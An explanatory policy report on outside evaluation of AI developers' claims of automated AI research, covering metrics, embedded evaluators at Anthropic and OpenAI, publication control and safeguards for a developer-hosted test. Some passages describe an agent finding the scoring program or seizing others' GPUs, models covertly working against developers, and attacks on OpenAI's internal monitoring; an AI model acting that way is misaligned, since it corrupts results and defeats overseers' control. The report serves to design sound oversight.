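| Number of researchers | Companies, or third parties from public sources | Payroll records, public staff profiles |
| How a company divides its compute | Companies, third parties from public sources, governments in confidence | Cluster logs, cloud bills, stock-market filings |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers, instead of staff | Companies, governments in confidence | Audited accounts |
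| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with software from third parties | Time-tracking records |
| Self-reported productivity | Companies, with surveys designed by third parties | Running an anonymous survey of the same staff |
| Scores on AI research tests | Companies | Rerunning the tests, which needs the model and GPUs |

The figures that are easiest to check are also the least direct evidence of what agents can do. For example, compute's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but it would also rise if GPUs became more expensive. If a company spends $4 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, compute is 80% of the total. A 40% rise in compute prices would increase that share to 85% ($5.6 billion of $6.6 billion) without any automation.

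Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using several metrics together. A rising compute share would be stronger evidence of automation if researchers also spent less time on experiments and the company employed fewer of them for the same amount of work. Companies still hold most of this information. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by developers.

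### What reviewers can't do

An outside reviewer works with tasks and definitions that someone else chose. OpenAI set its own standard for a research intern and took its own measurements, and METR's list of its publications up to early November includes no review of OpenAI's claim. METR could examine Anthropic's index, but Anthropic had written most of the tests behind it. METR also pointed out a bad question in the staff survey, but a reviewer can't find out how people would have answered a better one.

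To rerun the developer's tests, outside evaluators would need the model and the GPUs, which they also lack for their own tests. A reviewer could instead pick results at random and ask the developer to repeat them. If 5% of the results were wrong, a random sample of 10 would have a 40% chance of including at least one wrong result (1 − 0.95^10), and a sample of 45 would have a 90% chance. At TasteVal's $282 a run, 45 reruns would cost less than $13,000. Ten reruns of a test that uses 256 GPUs would cost about $460,000 in GPU time. A large developer could easily afford that, but it would have to agree to the reruns.

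Reviews are also slow. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its review of the automated research section 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training new internal models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) noted at the time that the Trust hadn't.

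Readers of the public reports can check even less than the reviewers can. METR's full assessment ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and which findings depended on the redacted material. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

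In a small number of cases, the company withheld information even from METR because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics. METR can't tell how much this affected its conclusions, but its changing view of the bottlenecks suggests that a few more documents could have mattered. An evaluator with an employee's access could search the company's records for such evidence instead of waiting for the company to provide it.

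## Outside evaluators inside the developer

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems much like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who study whether models behave as intended. An outsider who works inside a developer on such terms is an embedded evaluator.

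The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm a developer's own work from assessments that apply independent methods. METR's reviews of Anthropic's research claims have mostly been the first kind. Embedding evaluators inside the developer could also allow independent tests, because they would be close to its models, code and GPUs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

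Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier each investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Only METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

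SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working on an arrangement that would cover model evaluations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

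OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, whose terms thezvi quotes at length:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI will provide selected unreleased models, training records and the compute for Apollo's own tests. Apollo will publish two reports.
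- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments. OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of a further assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
- Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs after training, with compute for its own tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027.
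- Goodfire will use its software for analysing a model's internal calculations to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because providing it is technically difficult, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

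METR takes no payment, but nobody has settled who should pay most evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model". The developer at least supplies the models and records in these arrangements, and OpenAI has promised compute to two of its evaluators.

None of the agreements described so far covers a test of AI research ability on a large cluster. OpenAI's four agreements concern the behaviour of models and the systems that monitor them, and SecureBio's concerns weapons. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest because it tracks how fast the company's research is speeding up, but it relies mainly on Anthropic's own tests and records.

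The access METR wants for other purposes would be enough to run a large-scale test of AI research ability. In October it proposed that outsiders experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That would include training code and the company's simulation tools.

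### How a hosted test would work

In developer-hosted testing, the model and the experiments run on the developer's machines, while outsiders design, watch or check the test. To host the 48 runs of the 256-GPU test within two weeks, a developer has to set aside 12 clusters, or 3,072 H100s. That is about 3% of the GPUs at a company with 100,000 H100s.

An evaluator working inside the developer saves $2.2 million in GPU time and can let the agent work with the developer's own code. But the evaluator depends on the developer for nearly everything, and the developer has an interest in the score. A high score could oblige the developer to take stricter precautions, but it could also impress investors, to whom Anthropic has already presented its progress on automated research. The evaluator therefore has to guard against scores that are too high as well as too low.

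**Agreeing on the plan.** A developer could choose a convenient date, offer a weaker model or drop a task after seeing early results. To prevent this, the evaluator writes down the model, tasks, number of runs, time limits and scoring rule before the first run. It can publish the plan, or keep the plan secret and publish a hash, which is a short code computed from the file. Any edit to the file would change the code. If the developer refuses a request, the evaluator says so in its report. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already provides for Apollo to list the questions it couldn't assess.

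The developer could run an older version of the model or quietly lower its reasoning effort. An embedded evaluator can compute a hash of the model's files at the start and end of the test and confirm that the servers loaded those files. An outsider who only sends requests can't do this.

A hash doesn't reveal the reasoning effort, so the evaluator also needs to repeat a fixed set of short questions during the test. If the model answers 80% of 2,000 questions correctly, chance typically moves its score by less than one percentage point, so a five-point drop would be a clear warning. The evaluator should mix the questions in with ordinary requests, since a host that recognised them could use the stronger settings to answer them.

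The developer's staff could read the tasks and train the model on similar problems, because the tasks have to be on the developer's machines during the test and the agent's requests pass through its servers. The evaluator should therefore bring the tasks in only when the test starts, and keep the data used for final scoring elsewhere until every run has ended.

It could also hold back two of the eight tasks until the last three days, when their 12 runs would occupy all 12 clusters. Much lower scores on those two would suggest that the others had leaked. But scores vary so much between tasks that only a very large gap would be convincing.

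The evaluator could search for a leak more directly if it could check whether anything resembling the tasks appeared in the model's training. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should routinely assess training runs, including intermediate versions of the model, the practice environments and the reward signals. After the test, the evaluator would have to treat all eight tasks as exposed. Replacing them would cost about $870,000 in GPU time and experts' pay, at the $109,000 per task estimated earlier.

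Twelve GPU clusters need 288 hours to complete four runs each, which leaves 48 hours spare in a two-week window. If the developer took back a cluster for an urgent job for more than two days, that cluster would lose a run. The agreement should therefore reserve particular machines for particular dates and let the evaluator read the scheduling logs.

Slow machines are harder to notice than missing ones. If other jobs slowed the shared storage and cut training speed by 20%, the agent would get through about 58 hours' worth of work in 72 hours. A half-hour reference job before each run would reveal most such problems at the start. These jobs would take 48 × 128 = 6,144 GPU-hours, worth about $15,000. Repeating the job after each run would show whether the machines had slowed in the meantime.

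The host could also help the agent too much, for example by lending it extra GPUs or having an engineer fix a stalled job. OpenAI's agents often needed human help with longer tasks, so unrecorded help could change a result completely. The evaluator needs a log of every human intervention.

The developer's scaffold probably gets the most from its model, but outside evaluators can't easily tell what is in it. They could use their own scaffold for the main result and repeat one task with the developer's. Six extra runs would cost about $276,000 in GPU time and show roughly how much the scaffold matters.

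The evaluator should start every run itself and count every run it starts. An agent that solves a task in 30% of runs has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in six (1 − 0.7⁶), so reporting only the best of six runs would make a mediocre agent look reliable. A developer that wanted a low score could dismiss successful runs as hardware failures. The evaluator and developer should agree in advance on what makes a run invalid, and the evaluator should apply the rule.

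**Reading the transcripts.** The evaluator's scaffold can record every request and reply, so the evaluator doesn't have to rely on logs that the host selects. The host could still send summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and the agreement should rule that out. Comparing the transcripts with the cluster's job records would catch hidden help, because a training job that matches no command from the agent must have come from someone else.

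The volume of text is a bigger problem. If a person needs ten minutes to read the record of one hour of agent activity, reading all 3,456 hours takes 576 hours, or more than two weeks of full-time work for six people. AI models have done this kind of reading badly before. In August, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reports. People should at least read a random sample of the runs in full.

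**Containing the agent.** The agent can also distort the result by finding the scoring program or taking GPUs that belong to someone else, and the host's monitoring might not detect this. In an October exercise listed by METR, one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Keeping the final scoring program off the cluster removes the most obvious target.

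A developer could redact enough of the evaluators' report to make the score meaningless. To prevent this, the two sides can agree before the test on facts that the developer may not redact, such as the score on each task, the number of runs started, the number that were invalid, the GPU-hours used and the human interventions. The agent's solutions could stay secret, which would protect any new training method, and readers would still learn how often the agent succeeded.

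After the model's release, the evaluator could repeat one task on rented machines. If the new scores were far outside the range of the hosted runs, the host's setup had probably affected the hosted results. This check would work only for a task that didn't use the company's private code, and the public model's safeguards could also lower its score.

### Control over publication

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had softened its position in some of the talks.

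Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it didn't want approval over whole reports, only the usual redaction of confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent.

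Companies have long reviewed findings before publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes terms under which evaluators could publish independently after a review and possible redactions. In a pilot study with four developers in early 2026, METR could disclose a company's non-public facts only with that company's approval.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's October terms also met a request METR made in the spring, when the company could still block a review altogether.

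Apollo's terms at OpenAI are stricter about what employees say. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published rumours. It would matter less in a hosted research test, where the main evidence would be scores and logs. But if an employee told the evaluator that a manager had reduced the agent's GPU quota, the evaluator would need to find proof in the scheduling records before reporting this.

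### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic likened its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent examiners in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up if they read as many documents as an employee does while designing their own tests.

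John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week, because few companies volunteer for this kind of oversight. Krell called the arrangement a pilot and also preferred it to none. Krell's objection is strongest when the evaluators have to judge a whole company. A single hosted test is a much smaller job, except for reading the transcripts.

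More staff would help only if an evaluator could hire them and if developers, who worry about leaks to rivals, gave them access. METR (2026) says its researchers can view transcripts only from models they have permission to see, so it can work with several developers without giving every employee access to everything.

### Commercial ties

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and some evaluators have commercial interests. Apollo is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it offers a product called Watcher that monitors AI coding agents (Apollo Research's *About Apollo*). At OpenAI, it will assess whether the company's own monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. An unfavourable finding might help Apollo sell monitoring products, but a favourable one might please OpenAI, a possible customer.

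To prevent such conflicts, Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent Apollo's results (Apollo Research). A conflict arising from a product that the whole company sells is harder to handle by excluding individuals.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information, but Goodfire turned it down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

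METR's rule against taking payment from developers avoids the most direct conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access. If a developer hosted the test, the evaluator would also depend on the developer's GPUs. Donors could pay the evaluator's staff, but the developer would still control the machines.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

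Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)). In an open letter, the three fired researchers said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They also urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing.

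Besides the violations of its rules on sensitive information, OpenAI alleges a breach of trust beyond what the letter covers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which the company's research leaders deny that OpenAI fired anyone for raising safety concerns. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private and has not explained the further breach.

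Outsiders can't settle this dispute without OpenAI's evidence. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* (thezvi), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't claim to have told the three what the further breach was. He expects the dismissals to discourage employees from speaking whether or not OpenAI had good grounds. An employee who noticed something wrong with a hosted test might now hesitate to mention it, which is one reason for the evaluator to have its own copies of the logs.

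### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

All three dismissed researchers say the November agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. Mowshowitz agrees. He points out that the agreements are short pilots, that the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal messaging on Slack, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He still considers the evaluators good choices and the projects a worthwhile first step.

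Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Von Arx argues that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

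OpenAI responds that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. The embedded evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

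The critics are right that this is less access than an employee has. But for a hosted research test, Slack and unrestricted interviews would matter less than control over the runs. METR's freedom to choose its own experiments within one training run is a useful precedent, and OpenAI could offer the same freedom within a GPU quota. An evaluator who wanted to know how closely the test resembled real research at OpenAI would still need to talk to its researchers.

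### What rules require on access and compute

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a rule on compute. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models promise to give evaluation teams enough compute for long, parallel and repeated runs. They also promise enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that can make a model look less capable than it is. The Code sets no minimum number of GPU-hours, so a developer could argue that a test on one GPU is enough.

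Signatories also agree to use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own. They can skip this step if the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The second exception could matter for cluster tests, because few outside organisations have the staff to run one.

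California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. Another California bill, SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some legal protection in return. AB 1405, also from 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct. Rules like these could help with conflicts of interest, but evaluators would still have to negotiate for access to GPUs.

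According to CNBC, the voluntary accord that President Trump presented in September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports OpenAI's claim that its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord. None of the four covers research ability, so a developer could apparently treat the accord as satisfied without letting an outsider run a research test on its cluster.
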